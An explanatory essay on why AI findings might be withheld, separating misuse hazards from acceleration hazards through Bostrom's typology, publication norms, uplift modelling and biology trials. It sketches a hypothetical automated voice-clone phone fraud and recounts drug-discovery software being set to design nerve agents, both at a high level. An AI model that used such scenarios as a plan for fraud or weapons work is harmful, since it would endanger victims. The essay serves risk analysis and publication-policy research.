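# Misuse and acceleration as separate reasons to withhold AI findings

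## What are the two reasons for withholding an AI finding?

Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers, like most scientists, usually publish their results. Sometimes a researcher or a company withholds one because spreading it could do harm, and there are two different reasons for concern. A result poses a misuse hazard if it might help someone carry out a specific harmful act, such as fraud or breaking into a computer network. It poses an acceleration hazard if it might make AI in general advance sooner, which would leave governments, companies and safety researchers less time to prepare for more capable systems. One paper can pose both hazards, but the harm would come about through different people in each case, and a precaution that works well against misuse may do nothing about acceleration.

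Misuse and acceleration are both information hazards. Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) defines the term as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. An explainer written for the research group Convergence Analysis points out that "hazard" refers to a risk, so a paper on a plausibly dangerous technique can be an information hazard even if the technique later proves safe. It adds that the people at risk are often not the ones who learn the information. It also says that the label fits whole fields poorly, and that without a specific reason to expect harm, one should speak at most of a potential hazard. That advice is hard to apply to acceleration, since almost any good result might speed AI up a little.

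### Findings, and the ways of holding them back

A finding is knowledge that comes out of AI research, such as a training method, an architecture (the design of the network), a measurement of what a model can do, or an attack that gets round a model's safeguards. It differs from a trained model, whose weights, or parameters, are a very large set of numbers produced by training. Anyone who has the weights and enough hardware can run the model. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, uses "open weights" for parameters that the public can broadly download, and notes that a developer cannot recall the copies. Nobody can recall a published finding either, but only readers who know what to do with it can use it.

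How much a reader must already know to use a finding depends on what the team publishes. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, list the options as basic results and insights, detailed results, code, datasets, trained networks, and easy-to-use tools. A paper without code or tools is harder for unskilled attackers and defenders to apply, although it often leads to further work that makes applying it easier. For example, *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), a study of how people can manipulate the sources that AI search tools cite, reports its measurements, which help defenders judge how serious the problem is, but withholds the templates for generating the manipulative content. Part of the justification is that would-be manipulators can already buy the know-how.

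Withholding covers any limit on sharing a finding, from a short delay to silence. Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019), in *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research*, treat timing and audience as separate choices from content. A team can set a release date, as is common in information security. It can also reassess every couple of months, wait for an outside event such as another group publishing the same technique, or release weaker versions first. It can restrict the audience to people who ask and pass a case-by-case check, to organisations that an auditor has recognised as safe, or to an informal circle of trusted groups. Vetted access means that someone checks recipients' identity, purpose and security.

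Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, orders four options from most to least open: full publication, publication with redactions, controlled access for vetted outsiders, and delayed release. Even with delayed release, the team announces immediately that it is withholding something and why. Complete silence, where nobody outside knows the finding exists, is not an option. This exclusion makes sense because nobody can contest a secret they have never heard of. But the announcement also reveals information. Bostrom observed that showing something is possible can help others achieve it, and that an adversary who notices someone trying to conceal an idea may infer that it is valuable.

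Restraint can also begin before a paper is finished, or come from outside the research team. *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?* (Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley, 2019) describes an exercise in which AI researchers acted as a company's review panel. Many of them thought it easier to prevent misuse while designing a project than after finishing it. The write-up adds that it may be better not to start a project with serious expected harms than to finish it and withhold the result. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) sets out a system in which high-risk organisations would submit their results to an authority before publishing. Its American precedents are the Atomic Energy Act, which makes nuclear weapons design information classified by default, and the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which lets the government block publication of patent applications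 that bear on national security.

### A fraud method and a training trick

One imaginary paper describes a way to automate a particular fraud. Software phones an elderly person, speaks in a clone of a grandchild's voice, answers questions and talks the person into a bank transfer, without a human operator. A second imaginary paper describes a change to how networks learn during training that works on every model and cuts the cost of reaching any given level of performance by a tenth.

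For the fraud method to hurt anyone, several things have to happen after publication. Ovadya and Whittlestone, who also use voice cloning as their example, divide them into awareness, deployment and sustained use. A would-be thief has to hear of the method and believe it works, and in an organised gang may also have to persuade a boss. The gang then has to find someone with the skills, reproduce the system from what the paper discloses, and fit it into the phone scams it already runs. The method also has to stay profitable, because the gang may go back to what it did before if banks learn to spot the transfers. When harm does occur, a court could identify the thief, the victim and the act.

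The paper's share of that harm depends on uplift, which is how much the finding raises the thief's chance of success over what it would be with existing tools. In studies described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers measure the uplift from AI systems in the same way, by comparing how well people do a task with an AI system and with a baseline such as ordinary internet access. A gang with its own machine-learning engineers might have built the automated caller anyway, so it would gain little from the paper, and a petty thief who can't follow the paper would gain nothing. Shevlane and Dafoe place the largest gains in a "Goldilocks zone" between the two, among people who can apply the knowledge but couldn't have discovered it.

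No thief appears in the story of the training trick. Engineers at AI companies read the paper because reading such papers is their job. They try the trick on a few small models, see that it works, and put it into the next large training run. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, explained the arithmetic in an essay on DeepSeek and export controls in January 2025. He calls an improvement of this sort a compute multiplier: with a multiplier of 2, a company gets for $5 million a result that used to cost $10 million. A cost cut of a tenth is a multiplier of 1/0.9, or about 1.11. The usual way to keep track is effective compute,

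$$C_{\text{eff}} = m \times C,$$

where *C* is the computing power that goes into training and *m* is how efficiently the methods use it, relative to some reference method. With the trick, a company that has $100 million to spend trains the model that would otherwise have cost about $111 million. Tricks can also stack. If ten of this size worked independently of one another, they would together multiply effective compute by (1/0.9)¹⁰, nearly 2.9, although none of the ten papers would look like much alone.

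A company could keep the saving instead, in which case its best model gets no better, though poorer rivals would find that level of performance cheaper to reach. If developers spend the saving on stronger models, each level of capability arrives somewhat earlier. The expected dates of those levels are called AI timelines, so the trick shortens timelines. Any harm is indirect, because regulators, banks' security staff and groups working on how to control advanced systems have less time to prepare. Whether this does harm, and how much, is disputed. But everyone in the chain did competent, ordinary work, so the training trick would have the same effect in a world without bad intentions, where nobody would use the fraud method.

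A delay also serves a different purpose in each case. Withholding rarely lasts, because another team may reach the same result independently (rediscovery) or someone may leak it. Leibowicz and her co-authors thought that a refusal to publish might delay similar research by only a few months or years, and suggested that reviewers ask what defenders could do in that time. Banks and phone companies could use this lead time to build detection against the automated caller, and then the paper could come out with much less damage. A training trick can't be patched, so lead time only postpones the developments that follow from it, and its value depends on what people do with the extra months.

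### Why publication is the default

Any case for withholding a finding has to overcome a presumption in favour of openness. Bostrom notes that hardly anyone defends ignorance as a general policy, though people accept many exceptions, such as trade secrets and national security. Navaie takes the scientific version of this presumption from the sociologist Robert K. Merton, who described four norms: scientists share their findings openly, judge a claim by its method rather than the authority of whoever makes it, put the work above their own interests, and subject everything to organised doubt. The fourth norm depends on the first, because scientists can't examine findings that nobody has shared with them.

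Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, write that AI researchers in particular value openness because it spreads the benefits of research widely and lets researchers build on one another's work. Albergotti (2024), in *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That's a problem for innovation*, gives the example of Google's paper on the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which greatly helped the development of language models elsewhere, including OpenAI's GPT.

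Publishing lets researchers build on one another's work, but with an acceleration hazard, that benefit is also the harm. Publishing the training trick speeds up other people's AI work, which an advocate of openness counts as good and a person worried about timelines counts as bad. With the fraud method, the benefit and the harm are separate, because defenders learning of the attack is good and thieves learning of it is bad. One can at least try to inform the defenders without informing the thieves.

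AI research has never been fully open in practice. Whittlestone and Ovadya point out that few teams always publish a fully runnable system, and that many leave out details needed for a straightforward replication. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026), which covers 11 years of papers from five leading conferences, reports that 27% of papers use open datasets but do not share code.

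Secrecy makes mistakes harder to catch, because outsiders cannot check a result they cannot see. Checking is already scarce. Navaie looked at ten papers on AI alignment (the problem of keeping AI systems' aims compatible with human values) and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. This was a tiny pilot in which one person classified the papers, but it would be surprising if such checks were common.

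Withholding a finding can also slow defenders. Shevlane and Dafoe say publication helps defenders by giving them ideas for protection and by alerting them to the problem. How much this helps depends on whether a good fix exists and is easy to deploy. Programmers can often write a software patch within weeks and send it out over the internet, whereas a flaw in master-key locks, which a researcher published in 2003, had no simple remedy short of replacing the system. Commey argues that withholding a model delays only people who can't get a comparable capability another way. If well-funded attackers can steal or buy a substitute sooner than ordinary defenders can, the restriction delays the defenders more.

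Withholding findings also raises concerns about accountability. Anews' *AI firms grow less transparent as models grow more powerful* (2026), relaying a report by Axios, cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which found that the most advanced models are now the least transparent and that companies disclose little about how they train them. RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль вместо безопасности* ("Control instead of safety"), relaying Reuters in October 2026, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI want a say over what outside evaluators of their models publish because they fear trade secrets will reach competitors. OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of one such report, about an incident at the Hugging Face platform, and removed non-public information, though the researchers said their main conclusions survived. Scientists object that the information a company considers a trade secret is often also information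 about a model's risks. Whittlestone and Ovadya worry more broadly that less openness gives a few wealthy research groups and nations disproportionate control over AI.

### Commercial advantage

The dispute over evaluators' reports is about trade secrets, and much of the secrecy in AI is about money. Fortune's *Google DeepMind losing talent to rival AI labs startups new data show* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind introduced tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive generative AI papers, to keep competitors from benefiting. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* suggests that industry may have become more reluctant in general to publish the work closest to actual applications. Protecting a firm's competitive position is a third motive for withholding, separate from preventing misuse or acceleration, since a leak need not harm anyone outside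 the firm.

In practice, the commercial motive is hard to separate from concern about acceleration. A company that discovers the training trick has good business reasons to keep it private, and doing so does slow its rivals. But the company still uses the trick, so its own models improve faster, and if it leads the field, the frontier advances faster too. Someone who withheld the trick for fear of acceleration would have to consider whether to use it at all, which a company protecting its commercial advantage has no need to do. The fraud method has little commercial value to a legitimate AI company, so it is easier to believe such a company when it says it is withholding the method for public safety.

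To outsiders, though, withholding looks the same whatever the motive. Whittlestone and Ovadya want established processes for publication decisions, partly so that labs cannot cite misuse as an excuse for keeping advances to themselves. Navaie accepts commercial confidentiality as a legitimate concern but lists it separately from information hazards, and fears that the information-hazard exception could become a cover for "selective opacity". The proposed remedy is a committee with independent members, who complete and sign a form for each restriction and set a date or condition for reconsidering it. The first item on the form is a threat model stating who could misuse the material, how, and at what scale. The team with the fraud method can complete this item, but the team with the training trick has no potential misuser to name. Because a missing item is itself a reason to refuse a restriction,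 the second team's request would fail even if its fear of acceleration were honest.

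## Does the standard typology of information hazards separate them?

A form that asks who might misuse a finding has nowhere to record the training trick. Bostrom's 2011 typology offers more categories, sorting information hazards both by how the information travels and by the harm it leads to. The sorting by harm has six groups. Most have little bearing on AI research, since they cover harms such as spoiled endings, embarrassment, and insurance markets that collapse once people know their own risks. Misuse and acceleration belong mainly in two groups, adversarial risks and risks from development.

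### Enemies, competitors and development

Bostrom defines an enemy hazard as the risk that "by obtaining information our enemy or potential enemy becomes stronger" and so threatens us more. His simplest example is a burglar who knows where we keep our money and when we will be home. A competitiveness hazard is the risk that a competitor gains strength from information and weakens our position. This can happen without any ill will, as when a rival job applicant knows more and gets the job. Bostrom treats the loss of a firm's intellectual property to another firm as a special case of competitiveness hazard.

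A development hazard is much broader. Progress in a field of knowledge can create new technological, organisational or economic capabilities, and these can have bad consequences "independently of any particular extant competitive context". His main example is basic research in quantum and particle physics, which laid the foundations for the bombs that killed perhaps 200,000 people in Hiroshima and Nagasaki, although many physicists had entered the profession for the joy of discovery. He also includes medical and agricultural advances that reduce infant mortality, because they might lead to overpopulation. The typology treats dangerously capable AI like any other hazardous technology. AI research may draw on neuroscience, probability theory and semiconductor physics, so a finding that speeds it up may come from outside an AI lab.

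Bostrom distinguishes these hazards by whether the threat arises from the "extant competitive context". A technology poses an enemy or competitiveness hazard if it threatens us because it would strengthen an enemy or rival we already have. It poses a development hazard if it would probably cause a severe accident, or if it lends itself to abuse by a wide range of individuals, groups or states. Bostrom concedes that the distinction is "somewhat vague" and that one technology can pose both kinds of hazard.

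By this test, the fraud method is a development hazard because any gang could use it, even though all the harm it causes is deliberate. The training trick is also a development hazard because the dangers of more capable AI don't depend on an existing rivalry. The test therefore puts two papers with almost nothing in common in the same category.

The fraud method and the training trick can also change category depending on who sorts them, because Bostrom's adversarial categories concern "our" enemies and "our" competitors. A bank that a known gang already targets could call the fraud method an enemy hazard, and a company whose rivals adopt the training trick faces a competitiveness hazard. The distinction between misuse and acceleration varies less, because it depends on how the harm comes about and not on who does the sorting.

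The table applies Bostrom's definitions to four findings that he did not classify himself. Two come from the papers on fraud and training. The third is a hypothetical flaw in the image-recognition software that one army uses in its drones. The fourth is a breakthrough in automatically detecting software vulnerabilities, which some groups considered in the review-panel exercise that Leibowicz and colleagues described.

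| Finding | Bostrom's category | Misuse hazard | Acceleration hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated phone fraud | Development | Yes | Hardly any |
| Flaw in one army's drone software | Enemy | Yes | None |
| Automatic detection of software vulnerabilities | Development; also enemy, if a known hostile state would use it | Yes | Small, unless the method improves AI coding in general |
| Training trick | Development; also competitiveness, for a firm whose rivals adopt it | No specific harmful act | Yes |

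Bostrom set out to catalogue the ways true information can do harm, not to establish how common or serious each one is, so this isn't really a fault in his scheme. But it would be a mistake to treat "development hazard" as another name for acceleration.

It would also be a mistake because the definition of a development hazard doesn't mention time. It covers capabilities that arise and do harm, whether they arise in 2030 or 2040, whereas an acceleration hazard depends entirely on when they arise. Someone who thinks that a certain level of AI will arrive whatever anyone publishes could still object to publishing the training trick, because that would make it arrive sooner.

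Bostrom also sorts information hazards by how the information travels, which is more useful here. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, which may be all that a "suitably prepared developer" needs. An attention hazard comes from pointing people towards something potent that they could already have found, which helps an adversary who has countless options and doesn't know which to pursue. Leaving out the code hinders unskilled thieves, but it would do much less to contain the training trick, because engineers at AI companies are the kind of prepared developers Bostrom has in mind. They also have more ideas than they can test, so even a hint about which one works would save them effort.

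### The military technology tree

Bostrom does discuss timing, but under enemy hazard, in an argument about military research. A country's inventions tend to reach its enemies, who observe its tactics, steal its blueprints or benefit from leaks, and sometimes they gain more from an invention than the country does. The United States relies so heavily on electronics that effective electromagnetic pulse weapons would favour its adversaries, so Bostrom suggests that it might choose not to pursue them aggressively.

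Bostrom accepts that a leader can stay ahead by inventing faster than its discoveries leak, but he describes a situation in which this fails. Suppose a country is already far superior and faces little serious threat, but its secrets leak faster as the gap widens, so it can't stay more than about one generation of weapons ahead of its enemies. Inventing faster then doesn't increase its lead and only hurries both sides up the technology tree (in which each invention opens the way to the next), "perhaps to levels where wars become more destructive".

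Suppose the leading army introduces a new generation of weapons every ten years, and its enemy stays one generation behind. After thirty years, the leader has introduced three generations and the enemy two. If the leader introduces one every five years instead, the totals are six and five. The leader is still one generation ahead, but its lead has fallen from ten years to five, and both armies have far more destructive weapons.

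Bostrom uses nuclear weapons as an example. A country with overwhelming superiority in conventional weapons might be worse off if it rushed to invent a fission bomb long before its enemies could. The same applies to a country that hurries to build a fusion bomb when it could be confident of staying ahead in fission bombs. Also, if the hydrogen bomb is close to the best possible weapon for deterrence, everyone may eventually reach that level and the leader will lose its advantage. A leader that wants to stay ahead for as long as possible should therefore advance as slowly as it can while keeping an acceptable lead.

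Bostrom's argument is an early statement of the acceleration worry, with countries in place of AI developers and weapons in place of models. The main difference is that his argument depends on there being an enemy, because the harm comes through war. The worry about AI rests only on the assumptions that more capable systems are more dangerous and that people can use the time before they arrive to prepare. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes the AI version of the argument. If AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use systems at each level of capability for safety work before stronger ones replace them.

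Bostrom's advice suits only a leader with a secure position, and it isn't obvious that any AI company has one. He also assumes that secrets eventually get out, so he recommends slowing research. A company that used the training trick in private therefore wouldn't be following his advice.

### What writing on publication kept

Writing about whether to publish AI research has focused on misuse. Whittlestone and Ovadya start from a conflict between two principles in the Montréal Declaration, a 2018 statement on responsible AI. One is to restrict public access when misuse of an AI system is likely and endangers public health or safety, and the other is to keep AI research open to everyone. Whittlestone and Ovadya trace disagreements about publication to differing beliefs about the risks of openness and secrecy, whether withholding works, and how soon much more harmful systems will arrive.

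Beliefs about when dangerous AI systems will arrive are beliefs about the speed of AI progress, but Whittlestone and Ovadya use them only to decide how urgently the field needs new publication norms. They reason that if dangerous systems are coming soon, researchers should start designing review procedures now. They don't raise the possibility that publishing might make those systems arrive sooner, and they count scientific progress among the benefits of openness.

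*Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) is a longer treatment by the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies, universities and civil-society groups. It opens with the question of how to disseminate research responsibly "given AI's potential for misuse". Its six recommendations are for researchers, research leaders, and conferences and journals to consider downstream consequences, which include accidents, unintended consequences and systemic harms as well as malicious use. Acceleration would fit that description.

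The white paper mentions speed several times. Rapid progress has given the AI community less time to develop publication practices. Pressure to publish quickly gives authors less time to think about consequences, and a review process that moves too slowly for the field could provoke resentment. In these passages, Partnership on AI presents speed as a condition that researchers and reviewers have to cope with, rather than as a harm that a paper might cause.

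The training trick would probably get through such a review with little discussion. Partnership on AI decides how much discussion a paper needs partly by how close the research is to applications. Its example of remote research is a new technique for gradient descent, the procedure by which neural networks learn, whose possible consequences are too numerous to trace. It also advises authors to write about consequences in proportion to their contribution, so an incremental advance might need only a short statement citing earlier work. A cost cut of a tenth is incremental, so under this rule its authors wouldn't need to think much about how such cuts add up.

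One of Partnership on AI's warning signs may cover acceleration. It suggests extra scrutiny for research that departs radically from common architectures or represents a paradigm shift, which would include something as significant as the transformer. But it doesn't say what danger such research would pose, and most of its other warning signs concern particular uses or people, such as impersonation and effects on vulnerable communities. It cites Bostrom's definition of an information hazard when warning that a published discussion of possible misuse could give malicious actors a roadmap.

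On its website, Partnership on AI lists questions for researchers to ask about their work, such as who might use it maliciously, whether those people have the resources, and how soon another group would make the same discovery. One question asks how the research will change society in 20 years, which might lead a thoughtful author to consider acceleration. But the same page lists stalled progress among the drawbacks of excessive review. The organisation also judges that code for training on hundreds of processors is riskier to release than code for training on one, but it gives malicious use as the reason and doesn't mention engineers who want to scale up legitimate models.

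### Capabilities externalities

Researchers concerned with existential risk, meaning risk that could permanently curtail humanity's potential, use a different vocabulary. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, warn that attempts to make AI safer can "hasten the onset of AI risks". In their example, a researcher trying to raise a model's score on a measure of safety might improve that property alone, or might make the model more capable in general, which also raises the score. Hendrycks and Mazeika call the general improvement a capabilities externality, from the economists' word for a side effect that falls on other people.

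One of their examples is truthfulness, which a researcher can improve by making a model more accurate, more honest or better calibrated (so that its confidence better matches how often it is right). Greater accuracy clearly makes the model more capable, so they recommend work on honesty and calibration instead. They also ask researchers to measure a method's effect on general capabilities, for instance by checking accuracy on ImageNet (a standard image-recognition test), as well as its effect on safety. They don't regard capabilities as bad in themselves. A more intelligent model might avoid more failures, but it could also act more destructively or be easier to use maliciously.

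Hendrycks and Mazeika also provide a questionnaire for researchers to attach to their papers. One question asks how the work "hastens general capabilities or the onset of x-risks". *The Expertise Problem* (2022), a paper on learning from specialised feedback, concedes that better reward modelling (training a model to predict what people want) may improve leading AI systems and so hasten existential risk. *Representation Engineering* (2023), a paper on the internal workings of AI models, answers that its method only nudges the behaviour of a fixed model and so doesn't broadly improve general capabilities. Both answers are researchers' judgements of their own work, and people dispute whether research on models' inner workings is as harmless as the second answer suggests.

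The questionnaire also covers whether the work helps research on general goals such as efficiency, scalability and planning. This part would flag the training trick under efficiency but pass the fraud method, because it doesn't cover criminal use. Partnership on AI's questions would flag the fraud method and pass the training trick. Hendrycks and Mazeika take misuse seriously, and they mention that machine learning for drug discovery has already pushed the boundaries of chemical weapons, but they list weaponisation separately from the balance between safety and capabilities.

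A capabilities externality is still narrower than an acceleration hazard because it is a side effect of safety research, and the training trick is an open attempt to make AI more capable. The term also applies to the decision to do the research, whether or not anyone publishes it. *Pragmatic AI Safety*, a series of posts that makes minimal capabilities externalities one of its three pillars, treats the idea as guidance on how to do safety research.

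The side effect is also hard to measure. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), which Hendrycks co-wrote, still described the relationship between safety benchmarks and general capabilities as unclear. So a team that reports a better safety score may not know how much of the gain comes from a more capable model.

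## How does a published finding help someone do a specific harm?

Harm from misuse is easier to trace than a capabilities externality because particular people carry it out. A published finding helps someone who already wants to do harm by supplying something they lack, such as an idea or a working method. They must still get past the remaining obstacles before anybody gets hurt. In the fraud example, the gang already wants the money but lacks software that can hold a conversation in a cloned voice. Once it has the software, it must still persuade the victims and get the transfers past their banks.

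Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, turn chains like this into arithmetic. They estimate how many people attempt a type of attack, how often each of them tries in a year, how likely each step is to succeed, and how much damage a successful attack does. Leaving aside uncertainty, the expected harm per year is

$$H = N \times A \times (p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_k) \times D,$$

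where *N* is the number of attackers, *A* is the number of attempts each makes, *D* is the damage per success, and each *p* is the chance of getting through one step after completing the earlier ones.

Suppose 50 gangs each make 1,000 calls a year, and a successful call brings in $5,000. The voice is convincing in 10% of calls, 30% of the people it convinces agree to pay, and banks let half of those payments through. So 1.5% of calls succeed, and the gangs steal $3.75 million a year. If the paper makes the voice convincing in 40% of calls, they steal $15 million. But if banks let through only 2% of the payments, the same paper raises the total from $150,000 to $600,000. The theft still quadruples, but the increase is $450,000 instead of $11.25 million.

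A finding can also increase the number of attackers or attempts. Software that makes scam calls without a human operator might be no more persuasive than a skilled con artist but still do far more damage, because one gang could make a hundred times as many calls. A test of how often a single call succeeds would not measure this extra damage.

The numbers in such models are mostly expert judgements, since there are few data on harms that people can link directly to AI. A companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), concedes that treating each step as a plain success or failure is a strong assumption. For instance, an attacker can hardly fail at background research, but how well they do it changes the odds of success in later steps. Murray and colleagues also don't claim that their method works for diffuse risks that build up through cascading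 effects, such as disruption of the labour market. An acceleration hazard is diffuse in this sense and would involve no attackers or attempts to count.

### Uplift and the baseline

The simplest measure of uplift is a difference in success rates:

$$U = p_{\text{with}} - p_{\text{without}}.$$

In the fraud example, the difference is 4.5 percentage points with the lax banks and 0.18 points with the strict ones. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues prefer a ratio in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), dividing people's performance with an AI system by their performance without it. A ratio makes it easier to compare tasks scored in different units, but here it would be 4 for both groups of banks. It also becomes infinite if nobody could do the task without the system, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat that as a warning that calls for the closest scrutiny. The difference is more useful for estimating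 harm because one can multiply it by the number of attempts and the damage each success would do, so even a tiny difference matters when that damage is enormous.

Either way, the size of the uplift depends on the baseline, which includes search engines, published research and ordinary software. If a free online tutorial already explains how to build the automated caller, the paper adds little, even if it looks alarming. Some AI developers include the baseline in their safety rules. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes one framework that sets thresholds at "material uplift" beyond publicly available research or tools, but doesn't specify how much uplift is material.

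Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, use the term marginal risk for the extra risk that openly released models create compared with existing technology or closed models. Their assessment has six steps, which would work for a paper too:

1. Name the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
2. Describe the risk that already exists.
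3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence of additional risk.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against that additional risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

When Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven earlier studies of misuse, they found the analysis incomplete in six. They concluded that those studies weren't enough to establish a marginal risk, not that they were wrong. In their own analysis of two examples, they judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software vulnerabilities, because attackers already had good tools and defenders had better access to the systems. They judged it considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent, because open models let people without editing skills target a specific person, some of these models run on a phone, and good defences are hard to find.

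The judgement about software vulnerabilities applied to the models of early 2024. It also rested on the assumption that better models wouldn't dramatically shift the balance between attack and defence, so we can't assume it holds for later models. The six steps don't settle whether to publish either, because they provide no way to weigh the risk against the benefits and can't cover risks nobody has thought of.

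Another weakness of measuring from the baseline is that each publication raises the baseline for the next. Ten papers could take a gang from no method to a working one without any single paper showing much uplift. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should therefore disregard the common excuses that another group will soon publish the same result or that the paper adds only a little to what is already public. They suggest asking what decision one would want the whole field to make. This is a sensible rule for setting norms, but it may overstate what one team can achieve by withholding its findings.

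### What the trials have measured

The best experimental evidence on uplift concerns AI models and comes mostly from biology. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, these novices worked on tasks that together model building a virus from a known genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory and safety training, but no protocols and no teacher. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

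The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four people with AI models did so (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%). The uplift was therefore minus 1.4 percentage points, but a gap that small could easily be chance (P = 0.759). *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main term partly because the word implies an improvement that the evidence doesn't always support.

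This result leaves open whether the models helped. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, and with so few people finishing, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They later pooled the results from all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that someone with AI access was about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). So the data are compatible with a moderate hindrance, no effect or a large benefit, though probably not with a fivefold one. The novices with AI also tended to get further through the intermediate steps, and succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst case, since both the models and people's skill in using them will improve.

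The models helped much more with work done at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology problems that needed no laboratory work. Those with access to AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The studies used different people, tasks and scoring, so 4.16 and 1.4 aren't directly comparable. But the contrast fits the idea of a chain in which help with information leaves the practical obstacles in place. Participants in both arms of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because videos show how to do the physical steps.

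Neither study measures what a published paper adds. Everyone in the laboratory trial could search the open internet, including sites where scientists post papers, so the trial tested the effect of adding a model to the published literature. The computer study came closer in one set of tasks, where Zhang and colleagues gave the novices the published paper describing the underlying method. They say the results reflect interpreting a paper, with or without AI, more than searching the literature from scratch, and they think providing the paper probably reduced the measured uplift. But novices with and without AI all had the paper, so its own contribution remains unknown.

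A direct test would give the finding to one randomly chosen group and withhold it from another, with both groups using the same internet and the same AI models. Researchers would have to run it before publication, while they could still keep the finding from the control group. As Vaccaro and colleagues note about all such experiments, nobody can ethically run a real fraud or build a real weapon, so researchers have to use safe substitute tasks, and success at those may not predict success at the real thing.

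### When publication helps defenders more

Uplift measures only how much a finding helps attackers, but people who could prevent the harm read papers too. Shevlane and Dafoe's 2020 framework compares how much each side gains from a publication. Attackers gain most if they can apply a finding but couldn't have discovered it themselves. Even these attackers gain little if they don't read research or would have learned of the finding from other attackers. Defensive findings can also help attackers, since the design of a detection system may show how to evade it.

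The same questions apply to defenders. A publication helps them little if they already knew of the problem or would have found the solution anyway. Otherwise, the benefit depends on how many more people start working on a defence, whether an effective one exists, and how hard it is to get everyone to adopt it. A company can protect all its website's users with one change to the code, but a defence that requires millions of people to change their habits will spread slowly. The greater the potential harm, the more it matters whether publication mainly helps attackers or defenders.

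Publishing nuclear weapons research helps attackers more than defenders. Shevlane and Dafoe imagine publishing research on uranium enrichment in the 1960s. It would have made countries such as India and Pakistan more able to destroy each other's cities, without helping them build better bunkers. At the other extreme, publishing a software flaw usually helps defenders more, because flaws are easy to patch. There is also a constant supply of flaws to find, so attackers may well discover a given one themselves. These are good reasons to publish a flaw once the software's maker has had time to fix it.

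AI researchers have borrowed this reasoning from computer security. In 2019, OpenAI described its gradual release of the language model GPT-2 as an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from that field. People who favoured openness also drew on the field, arguing that malicious actors could easily build such models themselves and that defenders needed to study them.

Shevlane and Dafoe object that AI misuse often exploits a social habit, which is much harder to fix than a software flaw. They cite criminals who imitated a chief executive's voice over the telephone. The attack worked because people recognise one another by voice, a habit too useful to give up. One can warn the public, but people who stop trusting familiar voices will also doubt genuine calls.

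Automatic detection offers limited protection. An attacker can train a system against a detector until the system evades it. Even a good detector of cloned voices might require surveillance of phone calls and a lot of computing power, and it would sometimes flag ordinary conversations. Also, when the defender is a large technology company with its own AI researchers, it may learn little from publication because it is the party most likely to have made the discovery anyway.

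Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing would help misuse more than protection in a significant fraction of AI cases. They reason from general features of the field and don't count actual attacks. They also leave out the other benefits of open science, which could outweigh a loss of security. Their framework sometimes favours publication. The measurements in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, for example, probably help defenders more than manipulators, who can already buy the know-how.

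The balance also depends on what the team publishes. Leaving out the code mainly hinders unskilled attackers, while leaving out the trained weights hinders those who can't afford to train a model themselves. But if an AI model can explain a paper to a novice and write much of the missing code, leaving out the code will stop fewer people than it would have in 2020.

Shevlane and Dafoe also advise researchers to judge a whole line of work, including the methods likely to follow from it. One objection to OpenAI's caution over GPT-2 was that the model's text was too hard to steer to be useful for disinformation, but research soon began to remove that limitation.

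### Leaving out the details: a case from chemistry

In 2021, a speaker from a drug-discovery company told a Swiss arms-control conference how his team had used its software to design nerve agents. Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues (2022) report in *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective* that the team adapted algorithms meant for finding new medicines and used publicly available data. Such software normally avoids toxic molecules, but the team set it to favour them. According to *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a later review, the software generated tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours. They included known chemical weapons and new structures that the software predicted would be even more toxic. Nobody made or tested any of them. The team published the result as a warning and withheld the operational details.

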